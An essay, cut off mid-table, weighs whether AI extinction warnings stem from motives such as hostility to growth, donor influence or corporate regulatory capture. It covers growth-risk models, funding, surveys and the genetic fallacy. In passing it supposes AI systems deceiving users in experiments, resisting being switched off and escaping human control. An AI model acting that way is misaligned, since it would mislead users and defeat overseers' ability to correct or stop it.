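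Economists infer from the risks Americans accept for money that a year of life is worth about $250,000. American consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life starts out worth about six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

The time this takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling your income does you as much good at $100,000 as at $10,000, but when it is 2, doubling does you much less good at $100,000.

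With a gamma of 1, the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. It has to rise from 6 to 10, so consumption must grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. At 10% annual growth, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is *e*^(−0.4), about 67%, so this society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

With a gamma of 2, the value of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The value of life reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption reaches that level in four and a half years, and society should then switch the AI off, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

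| Gamma | How much richer people become | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in the model society should never switch the AI on, whichever gamma is right. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", and he offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter.

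In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. With a gamma of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for growth of 10% a year. Infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because rich people gain little from more money. But if the AI also halved death rates, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, society should accept a risk of up to 29%.

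Jones's model undermines the inference that people who want to stop AI are against growth. Jones counts only consumption and staying alive, giving no weight to values such as nature or simplicity, and stopping AI is still the best choice in many cases. But the model also gives accelerationists who expect AI to cure most diseases a respectable argument for taking a risk that would horrify most voters.

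Jones leaves out the possibility that researchers could make the AI safer while society waits, which matters for any proposed pause. When Tom Houlden extended the model to allow a pause, his code contained an error. In August 2025 he added a correction to *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, reporting that the new code does find cases in which pausing is best. In a later paper, Jones estimated that under most of his assumptions it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk.

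### Could growth make us safer?

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI is perfectly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on AI safety at OpenAI, drop that assumption. They argue that stagnation is dangerous too, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist.

Suppose the weapons we already have carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until somebody invents a reliable defence. If that takes 200 years, the total risk is about 18%. If faster growth brings the defence in 100 years, it is about 10%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of danger "state risk", because it comes from remaining in a dangerous state.

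Their second reason is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because another car matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The risk may rise at first and then fall, as air pollution did in many industrial countries, and growth makes the fall come sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's early account of this argument with approval.

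The argument has an important exception, which concerns what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk", the danger that comes from developing new technologies. In a passage that 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes, they explain that running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but speeding up increases it if doing twice as many experiments in a year more than doubles the danger. They conclude that the safest growth rate is then limited, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

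Carl Shulman, who has worked with Bostrom, raised a different objection to the 2020 version, and a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* repeats it. Aschenbrenner had treated the world as one decision-maker that weighs consumption against danger. But countries and companies compete, and each may take a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid. Getting richer doesn't remove that problem, and an arms race between rich countries can be more dangerous than one between poor countries.

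Trammell and Aschenbrenner are writing mainly about growth across the whole economy. An AI-risk advocate could accept their entire argument and still conclude that we should speed up vaccines, batteries and housebuilding while slowing AI, which they consider the technology most likely to kill us. A degrowth economist would find the argument harder to accept, because it implies that a planned reduction in output could leave the world exposed to its present dangers for longer.

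### The price of a pause

A long pause in AI development would sacrifice a great deal, whatever its supporters intend. Andreessen's manifesto says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". This assumes that AI would have saved them, as many AI-risk advocates also believe. It would be inconsistent for those advocates to cite the cures AI might bring when describing what is at stake, but ignore them when weighing the harm of a pause.

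About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, as in Jones's hopeful case, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Someone who counted only the lives of people alive today should therefore support a one-year delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, and oppose it otherwise. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the chance by about 4 points.

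Alexander puts the chance of extinction at one in five or higher, so he can easily believe that ten well-used years would reduce the risk by that much. For a critic who puts the chance at one in a thousand, the total risk is smaller than the required reduction. The two could still agree completely about the value of growth and medicine.

Bostrom has taken the harm of delay more seriously as AI has improved. "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. It compares aging to a fatal disease and building superintelligence to risky surgery that might cure it. Bostrom thinks it may make sense to move fairly quickly towards superintelligence and then pause briefly near the end, when researchers have the real system to study. He would be unlikely to publish this argument if his hidden aim were to stop progress.

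Critics also doubt that a pause would end on time. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although no law banned them, and the country burned more coal as a result. People blame officials for allowing an accident but rarely for delaying a cure. The agency in charge of an AI pause would have the same incentive to delay, so people who propose a pause should say who would end it and on what evidence.

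A cap on computing power would also restrict more than many of its supporters want. Biologists model proteins on the same chips that AI companies use to train chatbots. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology would reduce the harm, but inspectors would have to check what each data centre was doing.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes may have obstructed the building of AI more than anything AI-risk advocates have achieved at the ballot box, so they are a good place to look for an ideology opposed to growth.

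Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the opponents' main reasons were utility bills, water use and air pollution. These worries had some basis. The independent monitor of the largest American electricity market, which serves 13 states, attributed about $9 billion of a single year's costs to demand from data centres. In Memphis, Elon Musk's AI company ran dozens of gas turbines beside its data centre before it had permits for them. The worry about water is reasonable where data centres in dry places use it for cooling, and weaker elsewhere.

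The reasons the opponents gave suggest that they did not want less of everything, although Andreessen's manifesto, published three years before the votes, would put people who oppose new energy use in that group. Someone who complains about a higher electricity bill wants to keep more money to spend on other things, while a degrowth economist would often like electricity to cost more, at least for heavy users. The measures were also local, and a town that turns away a data centre does little to reduce the world's consumption if the company builds it in the next county.

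Some organised opponents of data centres do have broader aims. In December 2025 more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and several of them also campaign against gas pipelines and factory farms. A few of their members would probably be happy to be called degrowth supporters. But residents who read the campaigners' leaflets don't necessarily share their motives, and can vote against a data centre because of its noise without having any view on capitalism.

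Fear of superintelligence explains the votes no better, since an AI trained in the next county would be just as dangerous. Some voters may have had both worries, or may simply dislike AI. A council could learn more by proposing a data centre that paid for its own power lines, cooled its chips with recycled water and burned no gas. Residents who cared about bills, water and air should be more willing to accept it, while those who wanted to end growth or AI would still vote no.

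## Is the warning a project of the rich, or of the AI companies?

Most of the residents who voted against data centres were worried about things like their electricity bills. Accusers, by contrast, describe the people who warn about extinction as graduates of elite universities, funded by a few billionaires, who help AI companies sell products and shut out rivals. Some accusers add that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. These charges need separate evidence, because a movement could be socially narrow without serving the companies, and could serve them without distracting anyone from present harm.

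### Who belongs to the movement

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes critics who say that people working on extinction risk are mostly highly educated, secular white men from fairly wealthy backgrounds. These critics also say that the group claims to speak for humanity but overlooks harms that fall mainly on minorities.

The best figures come from a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, which Forlini cites to explain why the movement is easy to caricature as elitist. For comparison, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries, conducted in the summer of 2024.

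| | Effective altruists | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | 81% | 49% |
| White | 75% | No figure | 58%, excluding Hispanic people |
| Median age | 31 | No figure | 39 |
| Politics | 70% left, 5% right | No figure | 25% liberal, 37% conservative |
| Education | Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25 | 71% have a PhD | 38% of adults over 25 have a degree |

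The comparison with Americans is rough because many effective altruists live elsewhere, and nobody knows how well the survey represents the movement. But the movement is clearly young, mostly male, left-leaning and unusually well educated. It is less male than AI research, so a critic who distrusts the warnings because they come from men has at least as much reason to distrust reassurances from AI researchers.

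A narrow group can have blind spots, and O'Donovan and colleagues found some evidence of how they arise. When they asked researchers what worried them most about AI, 8% of the women named bias, compared with 4% of the men. A field with more women would probably spend more time on bias. This is a good reason to recruit more widely, but it has little to do with hidden motives, since people rarely overlook something on purpose.

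The fear of extinction is also much more widespread than the movement. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That group must include many women, conservatives and people without degrees.

### Who pays

A few donors pay for much of the work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By one estimate posted on LessWrong, it had spent roughly a third of a billion dollars on AI safety by early 2024. Jaan Tallinn is another large donor. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter in favour of a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, has depended even more on individuals. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (2023) reports that Elon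 Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget for 2021. Also in 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then still a non-profit, $30 million over three years. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said that it mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety. On the page announcing the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a strong example for anyone who accuses a small circle of funding itself, although Open Philanthropy disclosed them itself.

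The grant gave Open Philanthropy less control over OpenAI than the accusation implies. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted with three other directors to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Critics inside the movement complain instead that the money helped build the company they now fear most.

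In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI and biosecurity in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation that advised the White House on AI. Horizon said that it did not tell its fellows what to think, but a funder does not need to if it can choose fellows who already agree with it.

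Outside money pays for many congressional fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Two months after its first report, *Politico* found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping pay for AI fellows the association had placed in Senate offices. If a donor's money makes a fellow's advice suspect, that applies to both sets of fellows.

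The AI industry has far more to spend on politics than AI-safety advocates do. Leading the Future, a group of political committees started in August 2025, opposes state AI laws and supports candidates who favour light regulation. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. That is more than a third of the estimated total that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by early 2024, most of which went to research, not elections. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the group's biggest backers. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set aside another $65 million for state elections in 2026 and spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

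Philanthropists and AI companies are sometimes on the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The gift made Anthropic one of the largest political donors on the side of regulation. Some donors also own shares in the companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

The movement could still have too much influence even though the industry has a larger budget. AI policy was a tiny field in 2023, so a funder could shape it cheaply by paying a few dozen well-placed people. Voters have good reason to want to know who pays the people advising their representatives. But the money is weak evidence of motive, because Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook and could have invested all of it in companies that would profit from faster AI.

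Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, makes the harsher charge that for some advocates "AI panic is their product", their career and their income. Someone who works at a safety charity does have a reason not to conclude that AI is safe. But programmers at these charities could usually earn several times as much at an AI company, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon left such companies knowing they might lose large sums in shares.

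### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle worked at the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, and wanted to know why governments adopt rules that help particular businesses so much. "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) draws its answer from laws that once banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists publicly supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers didn't need to argue for the ban because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it.

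Nobody in Yandle's story has to lie or conspire. The Baptists are sincere, and they may never meet the bootleggers. The bootleggers do most of their damage by shaping the details of a rule, which the Baptists may not follow closely. In 1977, for example, environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air, and power companies could have cut it by burning cleaner coal from the western states. Mining interests in the east, where the coal was dirtier, backed a rule that in effect made every new coal plant install expensive scrubbers whatever it burned. The environmentalists sincerely wanted clean air, but they helped to win a rule that made it cost more than it needed to.

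Andreessen applied the model to AI in June 2023. His bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI suppliers from start-ups and open-source software. He argued that bootleggers usually win, and gave the banking laws passed after the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Reformers wanted to end the danger from banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks grew bigger.

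That is a serious warning about regulation, and an AI-risk advocate could agree with all of it. It also applies to Andreessen. Some people sincerely believe that regulating AI will lead to deaths, which makes them Baptists in his model. His firm owns stakes in start-ups that would gain if those people won the argument, so he may be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

To apply the model to a company, we need to know which rules it has supported. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models, which is what a company hoping to shut out rivals might ask for. But *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before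 a release would be "disastrous". Judging by this record, OpenAI seems to want few binding rules, which gives little support to the theory that it spread fear in order to be regulated. It might still have hoped that the fear would advertise its products.

Anthropic has supported some AI regulation, which at first sight fits the capture theory better. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that makes developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The strictest parts apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law would be a poor way to burden small rivals.

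### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Alexander argued in October 2026 that the corporate-plot theory is clearly wrong because experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander relies mainly on the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues for the views of outside experts. It found that fear of extinction was common among academic researchers, and that 72% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander also points to people who left the industry. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit, later estimated about a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Hinton's estimate was between 10% and 50%, though he is an awkward example of an outsider because he had worked at Google for ten years.

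Alexander's second argument is stronger. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, said he feared that companies racing to build AI would neglect safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the plan would help OpenAI raise money and win. Amodei's 2026 call to slow down resembles what he wanted in 2017, before he had a company of his own to protect.

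### What the surveys can support

Critics dispute how much weight to give surveys like Grace's. The fullest account, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

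Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the question implies that researchers can see the future and hides their uncertainty. When they instead asked researchers an open-ended question about their greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

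These results can be reconciled, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Another 4% named alignment and control, which an AI-risk advocate would count as much the same worry as extinction. But the answers to the open question show that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, and Alexander's readers might have thought they were.

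Some of Grace's own results are also awkward for a campaigner. In 2023, 55% of the researchers she asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful, 35% chose slower and 39% chose faster. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, so critics may suspect that it attracted people who already shared the funders' fears. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the subject only vaguely in their invitations and offering $50 for taking part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human AI on society. The response rate was just 15%, but O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, got under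 8%.

Karanam, a critic of extinction talk, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in universities as in industry. This is the most useful fact for testing the theory that companies invented the fear to make money. If they had, we would expect their employees to mention it more often than academics do, or perhaps less often if the employees knew it was false.

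### A sincere company can still gain

Alexander shows that many people at the AI companies believe what they say, but a sincere warning can still be good for business. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it. This brought the company excellent publicity, as newspapers around the world covered a program that most of their readers would otherwise never have heard of. Amodei, its research director at the time, was probably sincere in his worry. On Alexander's account, he was anxious almost to the point of paranoia about releasing dangerous work. OpenAI released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

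Beliefs and profits can also go together because people who expected AI to become extraordinarily powerful were more likely both to fear it and to start companies that built it. Amodei had his fears in 2013, before Anthropic existed, so its business didn't cause them, but it may have influenced his views since. A man with billions of dollars in shares may find it easier to believe that the safest plan is for his own company to stay ahead. Alexander's evidence also does little to show whether a company's lobbyists, who may not share its founder's fears, have shaped the details of a law to suit the company.

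In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Axios, he also called the plan in Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "regulatory capture". Amodei asks for laws that would make the leading AI companies assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

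Parts of the plan could hurt Anthropic, which would be strange if the company only wanted protection from competitors. A mandatory wait does the most harm to whichever company is ahead, and in November an independent tester ranked Anthropic's newest model first. A government with the power to block training could also block Anthropic's, and the Trump administration, which Sacks advises, had already ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

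Anthropic might gain in other ways. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost each company $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million. The size of this advantage depends on which companies the law covers, because a small company that never trains a leading model might pay nothing. A shared slowdown could also let all the leading companies spend less on competing with each other, as members of a cartel do. Amodei opposes a general pause, so Anthropic could keep selling its existing models.

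Legislators can deal with most of this without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. They could exempt small developers, have the government pay for testing, and bar companies from choosing their own evaluators. If Anthropic opposed those changes, Sacks would have much better evidence for his claim.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Many researchers who study biased algorithms, surveillance and working conditions agreed with the editors. Some of them also think that talk of future doom is a distraction that helps AI companies, because the companies would rather see a debate about future machines than face lawsuits over current ones. Gebru and Torres, who coined TESCREAL, have made similar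 arguments.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

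The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly in the first experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. They looked for the effect again in the larger third experiment and did not find it, so it was probably a fluke.

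The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. But they measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. The participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

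Funding for AI safety takes money from research on bias only if that research would otherwise have received it. Open Philanthropy's main alternatives were malaria, farm animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival other than AI, so researchers who study bias probably lost little when it chose AI safety. In November 2023, when extinction was prominent in the news, ten other American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, democracy and jobs. The two fields may compete more directly for students and for journalists' time, because a graduate who joins an alignment team can't spend the same hours investigating a hiring algorithm.

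Lawmakers have continued to act on present harms. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and in May 2025 Trump signed a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. They might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Britain is a better example for those who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Its government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, largely because of fears about the most advanced systems, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias. But ministers were shifting their focus to crime and national security at the time, and were also talking less about extinction.

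The claim that companies gain from the distraction needs further evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the version in which talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from current harms. It explains the timing more simply, by suggesting that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It also notes that the agreements OpenAI used to stop former employees from criticising it covered all criticism, including warnings about extinction. A company that wanted the public to talk about extinction would have had good reason to exempt those warnings.

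## If the motive were proved, would the risk be any smaller?

Suppose a prominent AI-risk advocate's diary were published and showed that the advocate had never worried much about AI and only wanted to end economic growth. Readers would have good reason to trust the advocate less, but the diary would not change how likely AI is to escape human control.

### Reasons and causes

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The philosopher Boudry gives the example of someone who attacks smoking bans because the Nazis had them. The attack fails because we have overwhelming evidence from elsewhere that smoking is harmful. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a senator asks who is responsible for a crisis, and the president dismisses the senator's argument as "politically motivated". The senator may well have had political motives, but somebody was still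 responsible for the crisis.

People also make this mistake in a speaker's favour. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who loses campaign contributions because of her position on gun control. We might admire her courage, but it wouldn't show that she was right about guns. Kokotajlo and Coxon both risked large sums when they left their companies. That is good evidence that they meant what they said, but sincere people are often wrong.

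In 1941 C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why he believes what he does. The name comes from an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." A reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that Bulverists try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while they themselves have reasons. The claim that people fear AI only because they are male, which Alexander accused Pinker of making or repeating, has the same form as the mother's reply.

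Lewis thought we should check whether a belief is true before looking for the motive behind it. If he believes he has a large bank balance, people have to check his accounts, rather than study his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help explain the error.

Lewis's advice is often harder to follow than the example suggests, because nobody can yet check a forecast about machines that don't exist the way anyone can check a bank balance. Yudkowsky, himself one of the accused, has defended asking about causes in such cases. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, he points out that we trust a chess computer's move because we understand the program that chose it, even when we can't judge the move ourselves. People who have to rely on someone else's judgement therefore need to know what produced it.

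### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Philosophers call an argument that undermines a belief by explaining its origin a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

This pattern would fit someone who chose what to believe by flipping a coin, or a mother who would admire anything her son did.

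The first step is to show that an AI-risk advocate would have believed in the danger whatever the evidence was, and accusers usually show less than that. Kahane discusses a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease started Marx thinking, it might only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe, or led him to look for good reasons, which then kept him convinced. A debunker has to rule out both possibilities. Likewise, it isn't enough to show that an AI-risk advocate grew up on stories about robot uprisings. The first step is especially difficult with Yudkowsky, who set out to build a superintelligence and later changed his mind about the danger.

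Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. Klement gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. We could conclude that a belief is probably false only if its source were usually wrong, such as a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Accusers have given little reason to think that AI-risk advocates are like the teenager.

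One of Kahane's examples applies to experts on both sides of the AI debate. Most philosophers think they can refute the view that only pleasure matters by imagining a machine that gives us any pleasant experience we like. The philosopher Tim Mulgan replies that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of those students become philosophers. Philosophers therefore agree partly because of who stays in the subject. For the same reason, agreement within either side of the AI debate is weaker evidence than it looks. People who find the arguments for AI risk weak are unlikely to take jobs in AI safety, while people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to join an AI company, and some who do join later leave.

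Kahane thinks a belief's origins matter most when people have run out of reasons and can only appeal to intuition, which happens often in arguments about values. Someone who thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity gave way to happier machines may eventually be able to say only that it seems so. An explanation of why it seems so could then seriously challenge that belief. The claim that an AI system will resist being switched off is different, because engineers can test it.

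### Mannheim on ideology

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the Hungarian-born sociologist Karl Mannheim made a broader case for studying where beliefs come from. He distinguished two meanings of "ideology". In the "particular" sense, we suspect that some of our opponents' statements disguise facts that would hurt their interests. The disguise can range from a deliberate lie to self-deception. Both sides still accept the same standards of evidence, so one can prove the other wrong. In the "total" sense, we treat a group's whole way of thinking, including its basic concepts, as a product of how its members live.

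Trump's claim that the warnings are a hoax is an accusation of the particular kind. Gebru and Torres's account of TESCREAL is closer to the total kind, since it concerns a worldview that people may have absorbed without any wish to deceive. This kind of analysis could be useful. People who have spent their lives writing software may find it natural to think of a mind as a program and of intelligence as the main source of power, and may never have noticed that these are assumptions. An investor who has made a fortune from new products may find it just as natural to expect the next product to solve any problems the last one caused.

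Mannheim wanted analysts to apply the method to "all points of view, including his own". By that standard, Sankar, who attributes the warnings to the movement that funds them, would also have to ask how working at a company that sells AI to the military affects a person's view of AI regulation. Kahane makes a similar objection to philosophers who use evolution to discredit only their opponents' moral beliefs. Evolution shaped their own moral beliefs too, so the argument threatens both.

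Scholars describe Mannheim's view of the genetic fallacy differently. E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim’s Sociology of Political Knowledge* reports that he did not think the fallacy applied to social and political knowledge, though he exempted the exact sciences from this view. Kettler and Meja, in *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, say he did not think an idea's origin could by itself settle whether the idea was valid. He hoped that comparing rival groups' partial views would lead to a fuller one. Both accounts can be right if he thought origins were relevant but not decisive.

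Kettler and Meja recount that Alexander von Schelting accused Mannheim of confusing what an idea means with whether it is valid. Robert Merton complained that Mannheim never made clear which kinds of knowledge his theory covered, especially in the case of the exact sciences. The same difficulty arises with AI, because a forecast of catastrophe combines measurements of what AI systems can do with guesses about how companies and governments will behave under pressure. Mannheim's method is more useful for examining the guesses.

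### What a proven motive should change

A motive matters when people are asked to take someone's word. Advocates often cite the number of experts who are worried, which amounts to arguing that the danger best explains the worry. Klement says a critic may fairly respond with a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. If the critic is right, the experts' worry is no longer evidence of danger, but the critic still has no evidence of safety.

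Finding the better explanation can be hard. *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* retells a story from Machiavelli about Florence after the Medici fell in 1494. Citizens who took office often changed their minds once they saw the details of government. The public assumed power had corrupted them and said they had one mind in the piazza and another in the palace. Similarly, Sam Altman may have reversed his position on licensing because he learned something between his two Senate appearances, or because his company's interests changed.

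A motive is also a reason to look for missing evidence. Suppose researchers run ten experiments to see whether an AI system will deceive its users, and it does so in three. A campaigner who describes only those three, or an accelerationist who describes only the other seven, could mislead an audience without saying anything false. An audience that knows about the speaker's motive should ask for all ten results, but shouldn't dismiss the ones it has already heard.

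Motives matter most when we decide whom to put in charge. Suppose one of the utilitarians Hendrycks fears, who would gamble with human extinction, were also the world's best judge of AI systems. A government could sensibly ask for their technical advice and still refuse to let them decide when to release a system. It wouldn't need to prove the motive first, just as a bank can reject an applicant for a job in the vault on much weaker evidence of theft than a court would need to convict.

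Motives don't matter when other people can check an argument or experiment. Once Tom Houlden had corrected his extension of Jones's model, readers could compare the two versions without knowing why he was interested in the subject. But outsiders can check an experiment only if they have access to what it used. When a company describes tests on a model it has not released, the public has to take its word, so the company's motives matter.

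### From 10% to 31% and back

The effect of a motive on testimony can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She then hears a researcher warn about it, and believes he is four times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it is not.

Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that look the same to her, the danger is real in 100 and absent in 900. The researcher gives a warning in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones, which makes 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms. After hearing a warning, she should put the chance of danger at 80 in 260, or about 31%. Odds give the same answer more quickly. A warning is four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so her starting odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9.

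She then learns that the researcher would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, because his salary or his ideology required it. He now gives it in all 1,000 worlds, and the danger is real in 100 of them, so her estimate goes back to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because learning that his warning wasn't evidence of danger gives her no evidence that AI is safe.

More often she would only suspect the motive. The table gives her estimate for different degrees of suspicion, assuming the researcher is otherwise as reliable as she first thought.

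| Chance that he would have given the warning anyway | Her estimate of the danger |
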